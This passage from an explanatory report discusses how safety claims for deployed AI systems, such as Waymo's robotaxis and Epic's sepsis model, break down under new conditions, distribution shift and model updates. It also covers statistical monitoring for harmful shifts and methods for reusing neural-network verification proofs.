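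The incidents also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. All the cars ran similar software, so a closure that confused one car was likely to confuse the next. The 13 incidents on three dates are therefore weaker evidence about the failure rate than 13 unrelated incidents would be. Successes have the same limitation, since a hundred cars passing one well-marked closure is little evidence of how they would handle a badly marked one.

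The spring incidents all happened within about six months of the start of freeway service, so Waymo's safety claim for freeways was probably never true for roadworks. An update between June and October could also have introduced another fault.

### How the failures differ

| | Blackout | Floods | Roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car recognise the condition? | Yes | Yes in San Antonio, perhaps not in Atlanta | No in Phoenix, unclear in the Bay Area |
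| What went wrong? | Remote staff could not answer in time | The car slowed but did not stop | The car missed the closure or gave priority to other hazards |
| First response | Pause the service | Exclude risky times and places | Stop freeway driving |
| Software change | More information about power cuts | Still in development in May 2026 | Installed in June 2026, more incidents by October |

A fix for one of these failures may not fix another. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they could not have kept the Phoenix cars out of the roadworks, because a car that doesn't recognise a closure won't request help with it. A better monitor might have helped in Phoenix but not in San Antonio, where the car detected the water but its software responded wrongly.

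Fixes can also compete for the same staff. The June remedy for roadworks relied partly on more remote assistance, which can run short, as the blackout showed. A large storm could flood roads, knock out traffic signals and force crews to close lanes in the same hour, and the cars would need remote assistance for all three. Evidence that the team can handle each condition separately would not show that it can handle all three at once.

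None of the three conditions was clearly outside the domain in Waymo's California permit. The permit allows driverless trips in any rain and, until November, had no exception for freeways. It doesn't exclude dark signals either. A monitor that only enforced the permit's terms would have stayed silent in all three cases. (The San Antonio and Atlanta cars were outside California, but the state's terms show how coarse such a description can be.)

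### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

When Waymo doesn't yet know how to make its cars safe in a certain condition, it can stop them from driving in that condition. The main advantage is speed. The flood restrictions took effect on the day of the San Antonio incident, while the first software for roadworks arrived four weeks after the Bay Area incidents. Restricting driving also avoids the risk that new software introduces faults, because the cars' driving behaviour stays the same.

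How well this works depends on whether the company can predict where the condition will occur. Freeways are mapped and don't move, so a ban on them is easy to enforce. It is also very broad, since it removes every freeway trip to prevent failures at a small number of closures. A ban on closed lanes alone would be narrower, but the cars would have to recognise the closures, which some of them failed to do. Planned roadworks are partly predictable. Waymo can remove the affected stretches of road from the cars' maps if road authorities publish accurate times and places, but crews sometimes start early or close another lane.

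For floods, the company depends on forecasts. If a trip has a probability p of meeting a dangerous flood, and warnings come in time for a share s of those floods, the remaining risk is

(1 − s) × p.

Suppose one trip in 100,000 would meet such a flood and warnings precede 80% of them. Even if the cars always obey, cancelling trips whenever there is a warning only lowers the risk to one in 500,000. If warnings cover 3% of all trips, the company cancels 3,000 of every 100,000 trips to avoid 0.8 floods, or 3,750 trips per flood avoided. Waymo could raise the 80% share by pausing whenever a storm looks possible, but it would cancel many more trips on days when nothing happens.

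The flooding in Atlanta showed the effect of a late weather warning. Maps can help with places that flood often, such as a dip under a bridge, whatever the forecast. Neither weather warnings nor maps would deal with a burst water main on a dry day. Waymo did not answer when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather.

Conditions can also change while the fleet is on the road. Cars can't leave a flooded district instantly, and those that stop may block people's way out. The operator therefore has to pause service early enough for cars to finish their trips and park. In the blackout, the streets were already congested when Waymo told its cars to pull over.

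Passengers also still need to travel. After her car's third stop in the water, Knudsen waited about 20 minutes for an Uber with a human driver, who then had to drive through the same storm. Cancelling a robotaxi trip reduces the total danger if the passenger stays at home, but it may not if they drive instead.

Smith told Transport Topics that a pause was the right response in the short term, but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world has to. He also said Waymo needs data from these situations, probably through a lot of supervised or manual driving. Narrowing the domain makes this harder, because a fleet parked during storms collects no data on driving in them. The company has to make up for the missing data with simulations and test drivers before it can justify widening the domain again.

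Who decides when to widen the operating domain also matters. Waymo's Field Safety Committee imposed the freeway restrictions in the spring, and the company lifted them after its software update, but the problem came back. In November, the DMV kept that decision for itself. Its restrictions stay in force until Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). This protects against a company being too confident in its own fix, as long as the department asks for evidence from roadworks the new software has not encountered before.

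### The fleet's crash record

Waymo answers criticism of individual incidents by saying that its cars crash much less often than people do. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

A comparison like this sets the fleet's crashes per mile against those of human drivers. City streets, freeways and country roads have different crash rates, so the human benchmark needs to match the fleet's mix of places and road types. It also needs to match the weather the fleet drives in. If Waymo parks its cars in a storm while people keep driving, the storm adds crashes only to the human total. Claims Journal reports the company's statement that it uses "statistically comparable" human benchmarks, but a benchmark matched for roads may still not account for weather.

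The definition of a crash must also be the same for robotaxis and human drivers. Companies have detailed recordings of what happens to their cars, while many minor collisions between human drivers are never reported to the police. Researchers can only estimate a correction for this. Serious crashes are less likely to go unreported, which makes them a fairer basis for comparison, but they are also rarer, so the result is less certain for a given number of miles.

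Modest errors in the benchmark would not remove a twentyfold difference. If the human rate were half the benchmark, Waymo's cars would still have 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That would be strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars prevents injuries on the roads and days when the cars operate, but much weaker evidence that the cars are safe in every condition their permit allows.

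Suppose 0.1% of the fleet's miles pass freeway closures, and the cars have serious crashes there at ten times the average human rate. Over the distance in which human drivers have 100 serious crashes, those miles would add one crash to Waymo's five. Because closures make up so few of the miles, Waymo's headline reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 95% to 94%, but people working at the closures would face a large increase in danger.

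Most of the failures in the three cases would not appear in a crash comparison. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the roadworks incidents in spring or autumn, and an ambulance stuck behind a stationary robotaxi does not count as a crash. A car that drives at speed among road workers without hitting anyone adds only crash-free miles to the record. Regulators have to count such near misses separately if they want to act before somebody dies.

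The record also comes from earlier software versions operating in earlier domains. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver, but the company had offered freeway trips for only about a month. Those miles can't show much about how the cars handle freeway closures with passengers on board, let alone with the June 2026 software.

The DMV's order is consistent with a good overall safety record. The department acted because robotaxis repeatedly entered places where people were working, and a low crash rate elsewhere does not reduce that danger. The ban may still lead to more injuries if passengers switch to human-driven cars on the same freeways. Estimating that effect would require comparing freeway trips alone, with closures counted separately.

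## How the world and the users change while the model stays the same

A certificate can stop being valid even when the software and the limits of the operating domain stay the same, because the mix of situations changes or people start using the system differently. Statisticians call such a change a distribution shift. Checks on single inputs usually miss it because each input may look ordinary.

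### Two kinds of shift

Let X be an input, such as a camera image, and Y the right answer for it. Some shifts change how often different inputs occur, written P(X). A wet winter brings more images of rain but doesn't change what counts as a pedestrian. Other shifts change the right answer for the same input, written P(Y | X). If a country lowers its default speed limit in towns from 50 to 30 km/h, the right speed on an unsigned street changes although the street looks the same.

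*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, calls a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in how answers relate to inputs "concept drift". The two often occur together. In medical diagnosis, for example, an epidemic can make a disease more common while a mutation changes its symptoms (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*).

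If only the frequencies change, and engineers know the failure rate in each condition, they can calculate the effect. Suppose a car fails once per million kilometres in dry weather and 20 times per million in heavy rain, and its certificate allows 2.5 failures per million overall. If a share q of its driving is in heavy rain, the overall rate is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 20 = 1 + 19q.

When heavy rain makes up 5% of the car's driving, the rate is 1.95, which is within the limit. At 15%, the rate is 3.85, well above the limit. The rate crosses the limit at about 7.9%. An ODD monitor would raise no alarm, because heavy rain is inside the domain throughout.

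An operator relying on failure counts would need about 10 million km of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise to 3.85, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Weather records would show the extra rain within weeks, so an operator that knows its dry and wet failure rates can recalculate the total long before enough failures accumulate.

This shortcut works only for conditions that somebody has measured separately, and only while the failure rate within each one stays the same. For example, if drains become blocked and the same amount of rain leaves deeper puddles, the figure of 20 is out of date.

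### New users and new habits

Chatbots offer unusually good data on how users change. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had language models classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts, so that no researcher read them.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Messages unrelated to work | 53% (June 2024) | 73% (June 2025) |
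| Messages about writing | 36% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| Messages seeking information | 14% (July 2024) | 24% (a year later) |
| Messages seeking technical help | 12% (July 2024) | About 5% (a year later) |
| Active users with typically masculine first names | About 80% (first months after the launch in November 2022) | 48% (June 2025) |

New users explain little of the shift toward non-work use. Among people who had joined by mid-2024, the share of messages unrelated to work rose almost exactly as it did among all users. A company that rechecked its system only when a new group of customers arrived would have missed most of this change, because existing customers had changed how they used the product.

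The study doesn't isolate the effect of users, since OpenAI also replaced its models during this period. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages per user partly to better models and partly to people discovering new uses for existing abilities. People could keep discovering new uses even if the model never changed.

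Familiarity can also make people check less. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of cases and its users at first catch 90% of the errors, so 0.1% of cases end badly. After a year without trouble, they catch only 60%, and 0.4% of cases end badly. The harm has quadrupled, but testing the model alone would still show a 1% error rate.

People learn how a system behaves and take advantage of it. Pedestrians who find that robotaxis always brake for them may step into the road more often, so the cars make more emergency stops than they did in testing. A driver who finds that a tug on the steering wheel silences a warning may tug it without looking up. Test drivers are unlikely to reproduce these habits because people develop them only after the system is released.

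### Predictions that change the outcome

A system's own output can cause a shift. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where a prediction can change the reality it concerns. The idea is older than machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the economist Oskar Morgenstern's argument that any authoritative economic forecast would influence the economy and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that a forecaster could in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

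Traffic forecasts show how both could be right. In an invented example, an app predicts a delay of p minutes on a road, some drivers avoid the road as a result, and the actual delay becomes 30 − 0.5p minutes. If the app predicts 30 minutes, the delay is only 15. If it predicts 20, the delay is 20.

Engineers who don't know this formula might retrain the model on each new result. Predicting a delay of 30 leads to an actual delay of 15, predicting 15 leads to 22.5, and predicting 22.5 leads to 18.75, so repeated retraining moves the forecast towards 20. But if drivers reacted more strongly, with a delay of 50 − 1.5p, a first prediction of 22 would lead to a delay of 17, and retraining on each result would lead to delays of 24.5 and then 13.25. Each round of retraining would make the forecast worse, even though the model fitted the latest data perfectly.

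A certificate usually gives a failure rate for version V in domain D, on the assumption that V doesn't affect how often the conditions in D occur. When people react to V, its release changes those frequencies. Recordings from before the release can't show that reaction, however many the engineers collect.

### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

These changes can be hard to separate in practice, as they were with Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk. Epic had built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

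In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model, testing it on patients from outside its development. They used more than 38,000 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. They mainly measured how often the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model achieved 63%, while Epic's documentation gave 76% to 83%. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients and that Epic disputed the study.

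Other explanations for the gap are at least as plausible as the model going out of date. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Defining the outcome differently changes the score even if the patients and the model are the same.

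University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reported that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. These are differences between hospitals' patients, which a hospital could have discovered before it switched the model on.

In a later study, the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Epic had included antibiotics among the model's inputs, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. If so, the claim that the model gave early warning was probably never true, regardless of any change in the world.

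The COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, clearly changed how often a sepsis model raised alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who triggered one rose from 9% to 21%. Cancelled operations had removed many healthier patients, but their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%, even if none of them would have triggered an alert. The remaining patients must also have triggered more alerts than before.

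The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model had become worse at recognising sepsis. But Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus.

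Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It scored between 82% and 92% on the measure described above, while the old version scored between 65% and 84% on the same visits. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. If the first had used a threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer cases. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis.

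Each health system in the study had fine-tuned its own copy of the new version, so the results don't establish how well it works elsewhere. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model locally. According to Epic, 95 organisations used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 still used the original.

### When a useful alert spoils the evidence

Sepsis alerts can also distort the records that researchers use to judge them. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture (a test for microbes). An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm can be recorded as a correct one. The researchers found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which is some reassurance, but they say the general problem has no standard solution.

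The opposite error occurs when an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of those flagged would become seriously ill without treatment. Doctors treat them and prevent 20 cases. The records then show ten ill patients among 100 alerts, so the share of correct alerts seems to be 10% instead of 30%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect and found that a model's measured performance fell as its alerts prevented more harm, although the model hadn't changed. They warn that hospitals might abandon a good model as a result.

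Their correction adds back the cases that the model prevented:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − CE / P(A).

P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, here 0.1. CE is the model's effect on the overall rate of illness, here −20/1,000 = −0.02. The result is 0.10 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.30, as it should be. CE is hard to find because nobody observes what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment, which requires the untestable assumption that they have accounted for everything that influences both who is treated and who falls ill.

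A hospital could avoid that assumption by withholding alerts for a random group of patients and comparing the results to see whether the model still works. But once doctors depend on the alerts, withholding them may put those patients at risk, so the experiment becomes harder to justify as the model becomes more useful.

### Testing for any change and testing for harm

To detect a shift, engineers have to compare many inputs over time. They can test whether the data have changed at all, or whether the model performs worse than before.

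The conformal test martingale is one test for any change. It works like a series of bets that the newest data will look unusual compared with earlier data. If the data come from one distribution, the bets make no profit on average, and an alarm set to sound when the stake has grown twentyfold has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely.

Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a simple classification problem in which they knew exactly when a shift became harmful. The betting test reacted in much the same way to slow drift whether it was harmful or harmless. It also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first observation, because nothing changed after that. A robotaxi company would have this problem if it tested its cars in a dry city and started the betting test on its first day in a rainy one.

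Their own test checks only for harm, by comparing the model's average loss after release with its average loss on the original data. The loss can be any bounded measure of error, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

1. Choose a tolerance ε, the increase in average loss that is still acceptable.
2. Run the model on held-out examples from the original data. Calculate its average loss and add a margin for sampling error, to get an upper bound U.
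3. After release, compare each output with the right answer and calculate a lower bound Lₜ on the average loss over the t inputs so far.
4. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε. Otherwise wait for the next input and repeat step 3.

In an invented example, a model is wrong on 10% of 1,000 held-out images. Adding a margin of 2.5 points and a tolerance of 5 points gives an alarm threshold of 17.5%. After 600 new images, the model has been wrong on 24% of them and the lower bound on its error rate is 18%, so the test raises an alarm. An observed error rate of 18% would not have been enough, because the lower bound, which allows for chance in a sample of 600, would have been below 17.5%.

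Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerated drop in the model's performance at 10 points. Only shifting the digit's position consistently caused a larger drop, although a person would probably find that distortion the least troublesome. In another experiment, which added three levels of fog to photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. An alarm for every visible change would have sent engineers to investigate many changes that the model could handle.

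### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An ordinary statistical test's 5% false alarm rate holds only if engineers run the test once. If they run 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Daily checks on a growing set of data aren't independent, so the chance rises more slowly, but it keeps rising.

Engineers could divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all future checks, giving less to each successive one, but this makes the later checks very insensitive. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. Engineers can then check after every input for as long as they like. If the average loss never rises by more than ε, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, for example 5%.

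However, the test as described averages over everything since release, so a long good record can hide a recent problem. Suppose the model in the earlier example gets 10% of its first 10,000 images wrong and 30% after that. Its average error rate reaches 17.5% only after another 6,000 images, and the lower bound crosses the threshold even later.

Engineers can avoid this by starting a fresh test at regular intervals and acting on the first alarm from any of them. False alarms will eventually occur, but the first is guaranteed to take at least 1/δ intervals on average. With a new test every day and δ = 5%, that is only 20 days, so engineers would need a much smaller δ. At 0.1%, the guaranteed average is 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) found that a related method detects more harmful shifts sooner.

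### When the right answer comes late or never

A test for harm requires correct answers, which a deployed system often doesn't receive. A hospital may wait a month to learn whether a patient survived, and a car has no record of the pedestrians it failed to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow answers to arrive late or for only some inputs, but each delay postpones the alarm. If people label one input in 100, the fleet has to process about 100 times more inputs to provide the same evidence than if every input were labeled.

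One response is to monitor an outcome that becomes known sooner. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital using a model of 30-day survival could monitor how well it predicts 5-day survival. A drop in performance would be an early warning. But a treatment that delays deaths from the first week to the third could change 5-day survival without changing 30-day survival.

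Another response is to let a second model estimate the missing answers, then correct the resulting error rate with a small sample that people have labelled. Suppose the estimated answers imply that the first model is wrong on 8% of 10,000 inputs. On a random 200 of them, the estimates imply 7% but the true rate is 11%. Adding the difference of 4 points gives a corrected rate of 12%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this idea to continuous risk monitoring, with a limit on false alarms. The labelled sample has to represent all the inputs, because labelling only the cases that users complain about would miss errors that nobody noticed.

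When engineers don't have the right answers, they have to monitor changes in the inputs or outputs instead, as Naveed and colleagues found they often do. That is a good reason to keep tests that detect any change in use, even though they raise needless alarms. But these tests can't detect a change in the right answers alone. For example, a cut in the default speed limit would change the right answers without changing the camera images.

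### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can't tell from an alarm alone, even a reliable one, which part of a safety case has failed. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, therefore calls for manufacturers to use safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes each indicator as a measurement, a threshold and the claim in the safety case that depends on it. For example, the number of trips a taxi completes is not an indicator unless a safety claim depends on it.

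A robotaxi company might claim that its cars enter a closed lane no more than once per 10,000 closures they pass. To use that as an indicator, the company has to count both the incidents and the closures its cars pass correctly. The public records of Waymo's roadworks incidents did not include the second count. By the 3/n rule, it would take 30,000 closures without an incident to support the claim with 95% confidence, but a few incidents in the first 1,000 would be enough to reject it.

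Lagging indicators count crashes or other losses, so they measure harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to give earlier warning. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator might lower the cars' speed, exclude an area or ground the fleet while engineers look for the cause.

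A satisfied indicator is weaker evidence than a violated one. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They propose extra monitors for the indicators. One would raise an alarm if a loss occurred without any warning from the indicators lower in the safety case. This alarm helps engineers improve the indicators, but only after a loss has occurred.

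An indicator can also adjust the confidence in a claim gradually. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, divide confidence into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

Their example is a model that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives b = 0.956, d = 0.043 and u = 0.001. They then used their judgement to add some uncertainty, because the test images might not be representative. In simulated driving, a monitor recorded a violation whenever the model missed too large a share of the nearby cones in a camera frame.

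Adding one failure to the original count would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9554. Herd and Heinemann consider this reaction too weak for safety, so their method raises confidence gradually while there are no violations but moves some belief to disbelief as soon as one occurs. Reacting quickly is sensible, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability, so a regulator couldn't compare it directly with a failure limit. The method also assumes that successive periods are independent, but one badly marked closure can cause errors in many cars in a row. And the simulator had the position of every cone, which a car on a real road does not.

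### What should trigger revalidation

Researchers disagree about when a change should prompt a new check of the certificate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every medical prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements keep changing. This favours checks at regular intervals. Fixed dates are easy to enforce, but a yearly check could have missed the first months of the pandemic.

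Vovk and colleagues, who developed the betting test, proposed retraining a model once the data no longer appear to come from one unchanging distribution. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that this wastes effort on harmless shifts, and would act only when performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their argument is strong where errors are frequent and do little harm, as in sorting photographs, but weaker for cars, because a test can confirm an increase in serious crashes only after those crashes have happened.

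Part of this dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. A test for harm treats the certificate as valid until the data show otherwise. A regulator could instead require the operator to keep showing that the failure rate is below the limit. In the rain example, with a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion and an 80% chance of success in both cases, detecting a rise to 3.85 failures per million km takes about 10 million km. If the rate stays at 1.95, showing that it is below the limit of 2.5 takes about 47 million km. A small operator might not drive that far before conditions changed again.

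The trigger could also be a broken assumption rather than failures. A certificate could state the assumptions behind its calculation, such as heavy rain making up no more than 7.9% of driving. If a wet autumn pushed the share higher, the operator would have to limit driving in heavy rain or show that its cars had become safer in it. Limiting that driving would bring the average back under 2.5 failures per million km, but anyone still travelling in heavy rain would face the same rate of 20. A regulator who wants to protect those passengers needs a separate limit on the failure rate in heavy rain.

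## Which formal proofs survive a change to the model

After an update, test results from the old model are only indirect evidence about the new one. But engineers can sometimes calculate whether a mathematical proof about the old model also holds for the new one, using the old proof and the new weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

### What a proof states

Let f be a neural network, D_in a set of inputs and D_out a set of acceptable outputs. A proof establishes that

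f(x) ∈ D_out for every x ∈ D_in.

A proof of this kind rules out failures everywhere in the region, even on inputs that nobody tested, whereas most certificates allow some failure rate R. But it covers only the stated property. For example, a proof that a steering network never turns the wheels by more than 10 degrees doesn't show that the car will follow a bend.

A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) can't try every input, so it follows whole ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

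n₁ = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂), n₂ = max(0, −2x₁ + x₂), n₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

and the next computes n₄ = max(0, 2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

Since n₁ and n₂ can each reach 3 and n₃ can be 0, the verifier computes an upper bound of 12 for n₄. This bound is correct but loose. The true maximum is 6, because no input makes n₁ and n₂ large at the same time. Any claim a verifier proves from loose bounds is still true, though the looseness may prevent it from proving other true claims.

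### When the region grows

After a car meets unfamiliar inputs, engineers may enlarge the region D_in to include those inputs, or fine-tune the model, which changes its weights. Cheng and Yan consider both changes. Parts of the old proof may still be usable after either one.

One reusable part of the old proof is the set of ranges that the verifier stored for each layer, called state abstractions. Suppose the inputs in the example may now reach 1.1. The quick calculation gives n₄ a maximum of 12.4, which is outside the stored range, but an exact calculation for these two layers gives 6.2, which is inside it. The old proof showed that everything in the stored range leads to an acceptable output, so engineers don't need to check the later layers again.

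Another is the Lipschitz constant ℓ, which limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ ℓ × |x₁ − x₂|.

In another of Cheng and Yan's examples, every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, and the output changes by at most ℓ = 100 times the change in input, so it can move by at most 2. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, and the proof still holds if the permitted range is −10 to 10. This works only for small extensions. If the new inputs were up to 0.2 away, the output could move by 20, and the bound would no longer show that it stays within the permitted range.

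### When the weights change

After fine-tuning, engineers can check whether each layer still maps its stored range into the next one. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel. If a layer fails, engineers can widen the range after it and follow the wider range forward until it fits inside a later stored range. If it never fits, they have to verify the whole network again.

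A network abstraction is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. Engineers prove a property for the simpler network. If its outputs also include all those of the fine-tuned model, the same proof applies to both the original and the fine-tuned model.

Cheng and Yan tried stored ranges on a one-tenth-scale car that used a camera to follow a track. The car's network turned each image into a number that set the next point to steer towards. They drove the car, recorded features outside the original limits and enlarged the region to include them. They also fine-tuned the network four times in succession. The property held in every case. Extending the proof to the larger region took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time, and rechecking it for new weights took 4.19% to 37.52%. The figures for new weights include only the slowest of the separate checks, so they apply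 only if there are enough computers to run all the checks at once.

Cheng and Yan's proof covered only the last part of the network, starting from the features that the convolutional layers extract from the image, because verification tools could not handle those layers. They kept the convolutional weights fixed during fine-tuning. Retraining those weights would have changed the features and might have taken them outside the limits assumed in the proof.

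### How much change a proof can absorb

Suppose a proof shows that a network's output stays at least 0.5 below its limit throughout a region. The output is a weighted sum of the last layer's features, h, whose norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) never exceeds 10. If fine-tuning changes only the weights in this sum, by Δw, the output moves by

|Δw · h| ≤ ‖Δw‖ × ‖h‖.

A weight change of norm 0.03 moves the output by at most 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. The output is still at least 0.2 below its limit, so the proof holds and nobody has to run the verifier again.

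A change of norm 0.06 could move the output by 0.6, which is more than the margin, so the claim may or may not still hold. The output rises by the full 0.6 only if the features are as large as possible and line up exactly with the weight change. It exceeds the limit only if a large enough rise happens at an input where the output was already close to the limit. To settle the question, engineers have to run the verifier on the new model or find an input that breaks the limit.

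This proof is guaranteed to survive weight changes with a norm of up to 0.5/10 = 0.05. If the output depends on 1,000 weights and all of them change equally, each can change by only about 0.0016. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this rule for changes to the last layer.

Successive updates draw on the same margin. Two updates of norm 0.03 can together move the output by 0.6, even though each would be acceptable alone. Engineers must therefore measure the total change from the last version they verified, which may be several releases old. The rule also fails if an update changes earlier layers, because the features may then exceed a norm of 10.

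### Reusing a proof to save time

When the change is too large for such a rule, the old proof can still speed up a new one. Ugare and colleagues developed three ways to do this and tested them mainly on models compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely, or by pruning, which removes weights that matter little.

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) uses templates, which are regions of values at a middle layer that the remaining layers map only to acceptable outputs. The verifier creates templates for the original network and adjusts them to the compressed one. It then follows the inputs through the compressed network only as far as the middle layer. If the resulting values all fall inside a template, the proof is complete.

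Incremental verification works with verifiers that split a hard problem into cases. Many networks contain units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so a verifier can treat a unit's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. It can split each case again if necessary, which produces a tree. Ugare and colleagues save the tree from the original network's proof, remove the splits that helped little, and start the changed network's proof from the rest. In their best example, this reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

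Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, work with a statistical guarantee that suits larger networks. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability at least p, it can't change as long as the image changes by less than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

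where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

After an update, engineers estimate an upper bound ζ on how often the old and new models disagree on noisy copies of an input. They then subtract ζ from p, the lower bound on how often the old model gives its majority answer. With noise of σ = 1, p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, the guaranteed distance falls from 1.28 to 1.23. The method saves time when the models rarely disagree, because a probability near zero takes fewer samples to estimate. Estimating a probability of 5% to within half a percentage point takes 41,500 samples, compared with 216,900 for a probability of 50%. Each guarantee has up to a 0.2% chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies to the majority answer across noisy copies, so a car that relied on it would have to run the model many times on every camera frame.

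The table shows how many times faster each method was than starting afresh. A figure below 1 means it was slower.

| Method | Change to the model | Speed compared with starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Proof transfer | Quantisation | Median 1.55, up to 4.1 |
| Proof transfer | Pruning of 10–90% of weights | Median 1.48, up to 2.8 |
| Incremental verification | Quantisation, image classifiers | Mean 2.4, up to 43 |
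| Incremental verification | Quantisation, aircraft collision avoidance | Mean 3.8 |
| Incremental randomised smoothing | Quantisation, small images | Up to 4.1 (2.91 hours to 0.71) |
| Incremental randomised smoothing | Quantisation, larger photographs | 1.24 to 1.33 in the main test |
| Incremental randomised smoothing | Pruning of 5–20% of weights | 0.87 to 2.7 |

Proof transfer and incremental verification use the old proof only as a guide and check every step on the new model. An old proof that fits the new model poorly therefore wastes time but can't produce a false proof. Ugare and colleagues measured the effect on speed by changing every weight at random. Their method was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting from scratch on all five networks when the weights changed by 2%, but slower on four of them when the weights changed by 10%.

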